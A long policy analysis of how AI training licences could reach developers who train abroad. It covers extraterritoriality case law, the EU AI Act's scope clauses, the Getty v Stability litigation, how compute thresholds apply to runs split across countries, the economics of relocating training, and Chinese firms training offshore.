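American courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the federal law against employment discrimination did not apply abroad, so it did not protect an American citizen working in Saudi Arabia for an American company. Congress amended the law later that year to protect American citizens who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies controlled by American ones. Congress can therefore apply a law to American citizens and companies abroad, but it has to do so explicitly.

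If Congress has not said explicitly that a statute applies abroad, the court identifies what the statute chiefly regulates and looks at where that conduct took place. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors had bought shares on an Australian exchange and alleged that part of the fraud had happened in Florida. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because the provision chiefly regulates the purchase and sale of securities, and these purchases had taken place abroad. It also held that a general reference to foreign commerce, which many American statutes contain, does not overcome the presumption that a statute applies only within the United States.

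A law that only requires a licence before training would probably fail this test for the run in Norway, because the training it regulates happens abroad. A release licence is more likely to pass, because offering a model to American customers is domestic conduct wherever the developer trained it. The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release should therefore apply with little difficulty to a foreign developer that sells in the United States. The SAFE AI Act draft also sets conditions on internal deployment, but these would not apply to a model that a company keeps and uses only in Norway unless the final text made clear that they did.

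Congress could avoid part of the problem by wording the law to forbid anyone in the United States to start, direct or pay for a covered run without a licence. An engineer in San Francisco who launched a run in Norway without one would then be breaking the law in the United States. To escape the rule, the company would have to move the people who make these decisions as well as the computation. A court might still disagree about what the statute chiefly regulates, so Congress would be wise to mention foreign data centres too.

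### How far an American state can go

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Companies have often argued that this power also prevents a state from controlling what they do elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the broad form of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

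California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small enclosures. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so farmers in states such as Iowa would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that the law would in practice govern farming outside California, but did not claim that it discriminated against them. The Court held that this effect on out-of-state farming was not enough to make the law invalid. It left room for challenges to laws whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds their local benefits, and it distinguished California's law from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

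On this reasoning, California could probably require a developer to show that it trained a model under certain safeguards before offering it to Californians, even if the training took place in Texas. It would have much more trouble forbidding a Texan company to train in Texas a model that nobody in California would use. A requirement for Californian companies that train elsewhere falls between these cases. California has a real connection to a company with its headquarters there, but the company could move its headquarters to Texas. Illinois's SB 315 would face the same constitutional test if its duties applied to developers outside Illinois. These limits apply only to the states, and Congress can override state rules or write a national one.

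### What the scope clauses cover

*Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established and wherever the model was trained. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, whether for payment or free. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplified parts of the Act in July 2026, did not change these rules.

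Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when people use the output in the Union. That clause concerns systems, the products that companies build from models, so it is a weak basis for the separate duties on model developers. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A developer that intends to sell a large model in Europe may have to notify the Commission during training, but one with no such intention can rely on this exclusion. To license training, the EU would therefore have to amend Article 2 as well as create a new duty.

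To make enforcement easier, Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks and keeps the technical documentation, answers requests from the Commission's AI Office, and must give up the role if the provider breaks the law. The provider must still pay any fine itself. Free and open-source models need no representative unless they present systemic risk. The Commission's strongest measure against a provider with no European assets is probably to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

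California's SB 53 regulates "frontier developers". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. The definition does not mention where the training happens or any connection with California. Read literally, it would include a company in Abu Dhabi that has never had a Californian customer. A court would almost certainly read it more narrowly, since California's courts presume that state statutes do not apply to events outside the state.

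The lack of a territorial limit is useful when a developer has a clear connection to California, because nothing in the law's definitions excludes a model that the company trained in Norway. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not they sell those models. They have to publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to a third party.

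New York's legislature combined several tests in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and any one of these connections was enough. A frontier model trained in Norway would be covered once its developer offered it to New Yorkers or ran it on computers in the state for its own use. The amended Act may word this differently.

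### What happened when a claim depended on where training took place

British copyright law prohibits copying only if it happens in the United Kingdom, so its application to AI training already depends on where the training is done. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in England, claiming that the company had copied millions of photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. To win that claim, Getty had to prove that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

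In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded that Getty had abandoned its claim over the training of Stability's model shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence of training in the UK. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying the photographs. Some of its staff and contractors worked in Britain, so copying there was plausible, but its records were limited and the training process was hard to reconstruct. At trial its witnesses testified that all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside the UK. Most of it was in the United States, where Getty has brought a separate case.

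Stability is an English company, registered in 2019, so a nationality rule would have covered it wherever its servers were. The place rule made the servers' location the central question, and Stability held nearly all the evidence about it. A licensing authority would be better placed than Getty was, because a statute can require developers to keep records and let officials demand them. But better records would not have brought the training under the place rule if they confirmed the witnesses' account that it took place entirely abroad.

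Getty also relied on a market rule, the British ban on importing an "infringing copy". The term includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. The judge disagreed because the model's weights neither store nor reproduce the photographs. A commentator quoted by Pinsent Masons concluded that developers of models like this can avoid British copyright as long as they do the copying for training outside the UK.

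Getty's argument failed because of the meaning of "copy", not because the training took place abroad. According to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*, a win for Getty would have let copyright owners act against AI platforms operating in the UK, no matter where the platforms had trained their models. Taylor Wessing (2025) thought the effect would have been narrower, because users import the weights only if they download them. Stability could have continued to offer the model through a website with servers abroad, since the weights would never have entered the UK. Parliament wrote the import rule for physical goods, so it suits downloadable models better than hosted services. That is unfortunate for a regulator, because the operator of a hosted service can block British users, but nobody can recall a model once users have downloaded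 it.

In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, which she called novel and important. She dismissed the training claim but had the order record that Getty had abandoned it at closing submissions, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on it. She also refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings of trade mark infringement, which rested on activity in the UK. Training abroad had therefore not put Stable Diffusion entirely beyond British law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, and The Legal 500 still described it as current on 23 November. The appeal will not revive the training claim, whatever the result.

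Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem. It says that a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the Union market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. The Commission can check compliance without finding the servers, by establishing that the provider supplies the model in Europe, which is usually public knowledge, and then examining the provider's policy.

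Recital 106 is a limited precedent because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Article 53 contains the binding duty, which is to have a copyright policy, and it does not mention foreign training. The recital also does not make copying in Virginia an infringement in Europe for which a photographer could claim damages. A licensing law should therefore put its condition on foreign training in the binding text and have supply at home trigger it.

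### How three simple rules handle four developers

The table shows how pure versions of the place, nationality and market rules would work in four cases. In each case the training takes place outside the state whose law is in question.

| Case | Whose law | Place rule | Nationality rule | Market rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company trains in Norway for American users | United States | No | Yes | Yes, once it offers the model |
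| A Gulf company trains at home and sells in the EU | EU | No | No | Yes |
| A foreign company trains abroad and publishes the weights | United States | No | No | Only if free downloads count as supply |
| A company trains abroad and uses the model only internally | United States | No | Only if the company is American | No |

An American company training a model in Norway is the easiest case for the United States. A rule based on nationality can require the company to get permission before training starts, and American courts can enforce it against the company. Norway could also impose its own rule for training on its territory. It is outside the EU but adopts much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area. Even if Norway applies the AI Act in this way, the Act would not cover the training run itself, because it excludes development before marketing.

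The EU has no power over the Gulf company's training and cannot claim it as a European firm. It can insist that the company appoint a representative and meet European requirements before selling there. If the company has no property in Europe, the EU must rely mainly on the threat of exclusion, whose force depends on how much the company earns from European customers. A company that expects little revenue from them may stay out, and the model would then exist without being sold in Europe.

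A developer that releases a model's weights openly has legal duties in Europe under the AI Act. The Act covers providers that supply a model free of charge, and the European Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. Article 2's exclusion for free and open-source AI systems does not mention models. If the developer ignores its duties, the Commission can try to have the files removed from hosting platforms, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

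The developer may also clearly exclude Europe in the terms of its licence. Under the guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market then takes on the provider's duties. The Commission can enforce those duties against that company, but the company may know very little about the training. It would probably struggle to satisfy an authority that wanted evidence of precautions during the run.

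A rule that applies when a model is placed on the market does not reach a model kept for purely internal use. The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places one on the market, and a recital to the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A US rule based on nationality would cover an American company, and California already asks large developers for information about internal use. If a foreign company keeps its model abroad, the model's only connection to the United States is the harm it might eventually cause.

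A law can also apply because of where a model is used. A company may train a model in Norway and then copy the weights to California for its researchers to use. If California had a rule like New York's original clause, which included models operating in the state, the rule would then apply even if the company were foreign. But the company could instead leave the weights in Norway and let its staff use the model remotely. A legislature would have to decide whether a model "operates" where the chips are or where the person instructing it is.

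The place rule fails in all four cases because the training happens abroad. It works best in a case they leave out, where a foreign company rents an American data centre to train a model for its own country. Only the place rule covers that run, since American nationality and market rules both miss it. A national training licence would therefore need to apply to everyone who trains in the country and to the country's own companies wherever they train, with a release requirement for foreign suppliers. This combination would still miss a model that a foreign company trains abroad and uses only internally, and it could do little about weights that a foreign company had already published.

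### Whose threshold does a divided run cross?

Developers have ordinary reasons to spread a training run over several sites, such as the supply of electricity. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of finding two gigawatts in each of five places instead of ten gigawatts in one. If the sites are in different countries, which laws apply to the run depends on whether each law counts only the operations on its territory or all the operations used to train the model.

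Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train one model, half in Norway and half in Canada, and both countries require a licence above 10^26 FLOP. If each country counts only the computation on its own soil, each counts 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the company needs no licence. If both count the whole model, the company needs two licences. It would need a third if it were American and the United States had a similar rule that applied to American companies wherever they trained and counted the whole model.

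American rules have differed on whether the location of the computers matters. Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that, under one provision of the revoked 2023 executive order, the threshold applied only to training in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. A run split between two buildings in the same city could have fallen outside it. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same capacity figure but did not require a single data centre to meet it. SB 53 counts the compute for the original run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, without referring to location.

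SB 53 leaves some doubt about training runs that several companies share. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. If two affiliated companies each perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP of the same run, the model passes the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company does, because the compute test does not mention affiliates. The revenue test, by contrast, expressly adds them together. A court might close this gap by treating the parent company as the one that started the training. The EU's definition raises less doubt because it makes the company that markets the model under its own name responsible for it, even if others developed it.

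A developer can also split training between countries. It might pre-train with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in country B, then use 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning in country A, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If A's threshold is 10^26 and A counts all earlier compute, the developer needs A's permission for the second stage, although that stage alone is only a fifth of the threshold. If the developer instead pre-trains in A and does the reinforcement learning in B, it crosses the threshold after leaving A's territory. A would then have to rely on what the developer planned at the start. SB 53's phrase "intends to use" would help, but officials would struggle to disprove a claim that the company had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 and later changed its mind. A nationality rule avoids this dispute because a company from A would need permission before continuing in B.

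A different company may also carry out the second stage. If it downloads an open model and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it has used far less than 10^26 itself, so the same doubt arises under SB 53. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 3 × 10^25, so this company would stay below it. The original developer would remain responsible for its own model if it had placed that model on the European market.

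Counting all the computation used to train a model shows which countries' thresholds the run has crossed, but no single government can inspect the whole run. Norwegian officials can inspect the machines in Norway, and Canadian officials those in Canada. To learn the total, each has to trust the developer's declaration or obtain records from the other. A developer that hid its training across unregistered sites would evade any of these rules until someone discovered it.

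## What would it cost to train abroad instead?

A developer can train abroad by renting a foreign data centre for one run, moving the whole company, or building its next data centres in another country. People who warn that training will move abroad often don't say which they mean. A developer might arrange a rental in weeks, but moving the company or building a data centre takes a year or more.

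### Renting, relocating and building

| Kind of move | What has to move | What can stay | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting foreign compute for one run | Data and code go out, and the weights come back | Staff, headquarters, finance and the developer's own chips | Perhaps weeks if a large enough cluster is free |
| Moving the company | Registration, headquarters, rights to the models, and the people who direct training | Existing data centres and some staff | Probably a year or more |
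| Building future data centres abroad | New chips, power contracts and the money to pay for them | Everything that already exists | One to three years for a large site |

The times for renting and for moving a company are rough judgements. Sending the data is quicker. The 15.6 trillion tokens of text used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 62 terabytes, at four bytes a token, and a 10-gigabit connection can carry that in 14 hours. The finished weights, at two bytes each, can be sent back in 11 minutes. Video would take longer. Engineers don't have to travel, because they can operate the chips remotely, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* when discussing Chinese companies that use data centres in Malaysia.

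Renting chips is also normal in the industry. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The hard part is finding enough chips in one place, checking that the site is secure, and getting tens of thousands of them to work together. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, which in principle leaves plenty to rent, but it expects their share may grow a lot within a few years.

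A company that relocates has to persuade its most valuable employees to emigrate. Changing only its place of registration may achieve little. American tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the group does little business in the new country. Congress could use a similar test in a licensing law. The company may also owe tax on the software and patents it transfers.

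Building a data centre abroad is the slowest option but disrupts the company least. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. DayOne, a data-centre operator, says it delivered a 69.5-megawatt first phase in Johor, Malaysia, within 14 months. The Gulf's best-known project, the Abu Dhabi site that OpenAI and its partners had announced by May 2025, is slower. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will reach 1,000 megawatts in the first quarter of 2028.

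### Where the large computers are

Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60 to 63% between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's yearly figures as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

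To move one run, though, a developer needs only one sufficiently large site, not a large share of the world's compute. The table compares three American sites, which Epoch AI ranks among the largest in operation, with one in Malaysia and the one under construction in Abu Dhabi. The last column shows how long each whole site would take to perform 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, if each H100-equivalent performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation.

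| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.9 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 3.6 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 473 MW | 584,000 | 5.0 days |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (projected, early 2028) | Probably G42 | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | 1.4 days |

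These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Operators also divide each site's chips among many jobs, so a developer would seldom get a whole site. But a tenth of the Malaysian site would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 50 days. A run ten times larger would need the entire site for the same 50 days, and far fewer foreign sites could host it.

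Johor, where Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* places that site, is Southeast Asia's main data-centre hub. In January 2025, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia. Water supply and heat limit growth there. Fortune (2025) reported that the national water regulator had warned of widespread shortages within five years, even without the extra demand from data centres, and that the equatorial climate makes cooling expensive.

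The planned Abu Dhabi campus would eventually have 5 gigawatts of power capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but it faces a risk of war that a site in Ohio doesn't. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute by 2031, or 21 gigawatts, compared with about 11% for the other countries outside the United States and China. Multi-gigawatt projects planned in those other countries already total almost 24 gigawatts, although some may never be finished.

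A smaller developer would probably use a public cloud provider, which would leave it few countries to choose from. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins looked up every "cloud region" of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres where customers can rent computers. Only 39 countries had one, and customers could rent GPUs (chips such as the H100) in only 30 of them. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and all other countries had 52. Outside the United States, only the Netherlands offered the H100, then the best chip for training.

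A later census by Oxford researchers, which also included European providers, found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Both censuses count regions, not chips. Cloud companies would not tell Lehdonvirta and colleagues how many chips each region had, but interviewees said some had very few. Many of the 24 countries therefore could not host a run large enough to need a licence under current thresholds.

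For developers in most countries, training abroad means training in the United States. The World Bank puts the American share of global cloud computing exports at 87%. A British or French company that wanted to avoid a training licence at home would find the largest selection of chips in Texas or Virginia, from providers it may already use. An American company trying to avoid a US licence would have to leave the country with most of the chips, so a licensing law based on where training takes place would be much harder to avoid in the United States than in Britain or France.

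### Who owns the foreign sites

A data centre outside the United States may still belong to an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists open or announced American cloud regions in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and India.

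*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count, covering 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of them, but these included many of the most expensive, so the American share by investment value was 48%. Among projects described as being for AI, it was 56%. Another quarter of the AI value was in projects with no identified operator, so American companies ran about three quarters of the rest. Chinese companies ran almost none of it, although Chinese projects are probably undercounted.

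Investment is an imperfect stand-in for computing capacity, and the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi project began. Still, the figures suggest that an American developer looking for a large foreign cluster would quite often rent from another American company. Congress could require that company to keep records on its foreign customers and report very large runs.

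The two foreign sites in the table would be harder for American officials to oversee. Epoch AI thinks that G42, an Emirati company, will own the chips in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI will use them, so a rule that binds American developers wherever they train would still cover its runs there. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, so an official would have to identify the owner before asking what the chips were being used to train.

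### When does moving pay?

A developer has a financial reason to move if it saves more by escaping the licence than it spends on training abroad. As a formula, training moves if

s × (K + D × V) > A,

where K is the cost of complying with the licence, D is the number of days the developer has to wait for it, V is the value of a day, A is the added cost of training abroad, and s is the share of the burden that moving removes.

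How large s is depends on how the law is designed. It is 1 if the licence applies only to training on the state's territory, and might be 0.1 if the developer also needs approval to sell the model at home.

Suppose that compliance costs $20 million, the licence takes 30 days, each day is worth $5 million, and training abroad adds $150 million. All four figures are illustrative. The burden is

$20 million + 30 × $5 million = $170 million.

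Moving costs $150 million. It saves $170 million if s = 1, which makes it barely worthwhile, but only $17 million if s = 0.1, so the developer stays.

Delay accounts for $150 million of the $170 million burden. Doubling the paperwork cost would raise it to $190 million, and doubling the wait to $320 million. Only the wait changes in the next table.

| Wait for the licence | Saving if s = 1 | Saving if s = 0.1 |
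|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $70 million: stays | $7 million: stays |
| 30 days | $170 million: moves | $17 million: stays |
| 90 days | $470 million: moves | $47 million: stays |
| 365 days | $1,845 million: moves | $185 million: moves |

The developer moves if the wait exceeds 26 days when s is 1, or 296 days when s is 0.1. Gottheimer's bill sets a basic limit of 30 days for reviewing a model before release, but a training licence could take much longer if the authority had too few staff.

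### Checking the assumptions

The $5 million a day is roughly the cost of renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, which comes to $4.8 million. Larger sites cost more to leave idle. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Malaysian site at $17.9 billion, or $9.8 million a day over a five-year life. The Abu Dhabi site, at $37.9 billion, comes to about $21 million a day.

Those sums overstate the loss if the developer can use the chips for other work while it waits, such as smaller experiments or answering customers' requests. It could also apply for the licence while the data centre is being built. But a late model may cost more than idle chips. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from its models, and expects a better one to raise that by 10%, loses about $5.5 million for each day the new model is late.

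The example's added cost of $150 million is harder to defend, because it would more than double the cost of a run. Renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. If foreign chips cost 20% more, the rent rises by $28 million. Most of the other $122 million would have to come from lost time, about 24 days at $5 million a day, while the developer finds a cluster, checks its security and gets it working.

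A developer that already rents a suitable foreign cluster loses few of those days. Its added cost might be only the $28 million. In that case, moving to avoid a licence tied to the place of training would be worthwhile if the licence took as little as two days. Even with s = 0.1, moving would be worthwhile if the licence took 52 days. So the developers most likely to move a run are those that already have large foreign contracts, and OpenAI will be one of them once the Abu Dhabi site opens.

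Compliance costs hardly matter for very large runs. Renting a million H100s costs $48 million a day, so $20 million of compliance is equivalent to less than half a day's rent. If the value of a day equals the daily rent and s is 1, the developer moves when the wait for the licence is longer than the days lost in moving plus the price premium multiplied by the length of the run. For a 100-day run with a 10% premium and 24 days lost in moving, the limit is 34 days, so a 60-day wait would drive the run abroad but a 30-day wait would not.

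Training abroad also carries risks beyond the financial cost. The weights of a new model may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and somebody at a foreign site could steal them. The host country could introduce its own licence, which would lower s. The home government might also forbid the move.

### When a company plans many runs

A permanent move can pay for itself over many runs. If a developer expects 20 covered runs in five years, each with the illustrative burden of $170 million, a law that covers only training done inside the country would cost it $3.4 billion, or about 9% of the estimated cost of the Abu Dhabi site. A developer choosing where to put a site of that size could therefore spend up to $3.4 billion more to build and run it abroad without being worse off.

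The extra cost may well be smaller than that, because the developer has to build somewhere anyway and only the difference between the two sites counts. In a country with cheap electricity and quick permits, building might cost no more than it would at home. A country that introduced a place-based licence would probably lose future data centres before it lost many existing ones. But developers currently prefer to build in the United States, which received more than three quarters of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. They may prefer it partly because it has no licence, but power, finance and nearby customers would still attract them if Congress introduced one.

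If the law covers the country's own companies wherever they train, building a data centre abroad doesn't help, and the company itself would have to leave. Suppose it pays 500 key employees $1 million each to emigrate and loses 100 days of work at $5 million a day. The move costs $1 billion. If leaving removes the whole burden of the law, the company would recover that within six runs. If it still needs approval to sell at home, and leaving saves only $17 million a run, it would need 59 runs.

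A founder who hasn't hired anyone yet can avoid most of that $1 billion by registering the company abroad from the start. Even a small saving could then decide where a new laboratory opens, if it can find investors and engineers abroad. Officials at home would struggle to measure this loss because no existing company would have left.

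## Have rules caused training, or similar activities, to move before?

No AI law now in force requires developers to get permission before training, so nobody has yet seen how they would respond to a training licence. The closest evidence comes from Chinese companies that trained models abroad because of American export controls, and from companies that threatened to leave Europe or California over AI rules. There is better data from outside AI, on China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining and the price the EU has put on factories' carbon emissions since 2005. In both cases, researchers tried to measure how much activity went elsewhere.

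### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Two people with direct knowledge said that offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. The restriction sped up a move that had already begun. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

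Very little had to be carried abroad. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for use on about 300 rented servers, and colleagues in China had begun preparing eight weeks earlier. A 10-gigabit connection could have carried the same data in 18 hours, so the company either lacked a fast link or had some reason not to use one.

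Chinese developers typically leased chips in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. American rules allowed this because they restricted the export of chips to Chinese companies but not the rental of chips to them. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the rental would have been legal even inside the United States.

According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. DayOne runs two of them, including Nusajaya, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Indonesia. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. DayOne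 began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, so calling it "non-Chinese" is not quite accurate.

Individual deals varied widely in size. The table shows how long the chips in three reported deals would take to reach the European and Californian thresholds, assuming each chip performs like Nvidia's B200 (a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s) at 40% utilisation.

| Customer and location | Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
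|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 56 days | 559 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 9 days | 86 days |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned in March 2026) | 36,000 | 4 days | 36 days |

Tan doubts that the smaller deals matter, because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for a model at the 2026 frontier, but the same chips could take a model past the European threshold in two months, so a law with that threshold would have to deal with quite small tenants. The Tencent and ByteDance deals are large enough for a training run that every current threshold would cover.

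ChinaTalk estimates that compute rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and about a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These figures come from ChinaTalk's own model, and the newsletter calls them illustrative. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had projected that compute rented abroad would make up a quarter of all Chinese AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

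Besides renting, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American permission to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. This would have roughly doubled China's overseas supply. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. In November 2026 it also restricted large rentals to Chinese companies, as The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reported.

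Some of the work may now return to China. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia hardware and rentals in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. But Chinese chipmakers can't produce enough to meet demand. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* said that Chinese companies were also exploring data centres in the United States and Europe, through local entities with no obvious ties to China. The insiders expected trouble finding clusters large enough to train new models.

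### They went for chips, not to escape a licence

Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad to use chips they could not import, not to escape a training licence. The reports give no sign that a Chinese regulator wanted to stop their runs. DeepSeek's case supports this reading, since it had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the American bans and, according to the Financial Times' sources, trained at home. It may also have had another way around the shortage, as The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips.

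The case is therefore strong evidence that a company can move a training run to a country where it has neither its headquarters nor its own chips, using ordinary commercial leases. It also suggests how quickly a host region can add capacity when foreign customers want it. Huxiu puts the computing load of Johor's data centres at 10 megawatts in 2021 and 900 in 2025.

It is much weaker evidence of motive, because the chip shortage was a far heavier burden than most licences would be. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A licence would have to delay each model by at least six months to create a comparable problem. The earlier break-even calculation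 suggests that a shorter delay might still be enough to move training abroad, but nobody has tested it.

The attitude of the home government matters too. China had no obvious reason to stop companies from finding better chips, but a government that had just introduced a training licence would have good reason to object to companies training abroad. The one Chinese rule known to affect these runs bars companies from sending private data out of the country, so they customised models on Chinese clients' data inside China. Alibaba and ByteDance could hardly ignore such a rule when most of their business was in China, and an American developer would probably find it just as hard to ignore a licence that covered its foreign runs.

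Whole companies have also moved, at least small ones. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, soon after the US Treasury had begun asking about an American fund's investment in it. The Treasury's restrictions on investment in Chinese AI gave such a company a good reason to leave China. But Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no frontier training run to relocate. Moving also didn't put it beyond the Chinese government's scrutiny. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal.

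### Threats to leave Europe and California

On 24 May 2023, eight days after recommending licensing to the US Senate, Sam Altman told journalists in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). According to DW, he wrote two days later that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

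OpenAI then expanded in Europe, announcing a Dublin office in September 2023. In July 2025 it said it would sign the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, shortly before the Act's duties for those models took effect. The threat concerned ChatGPT's availability to Europeans. OpenAI trained its models mainly in American data centres, so leaving Europe would have lost it customers without moving any training.

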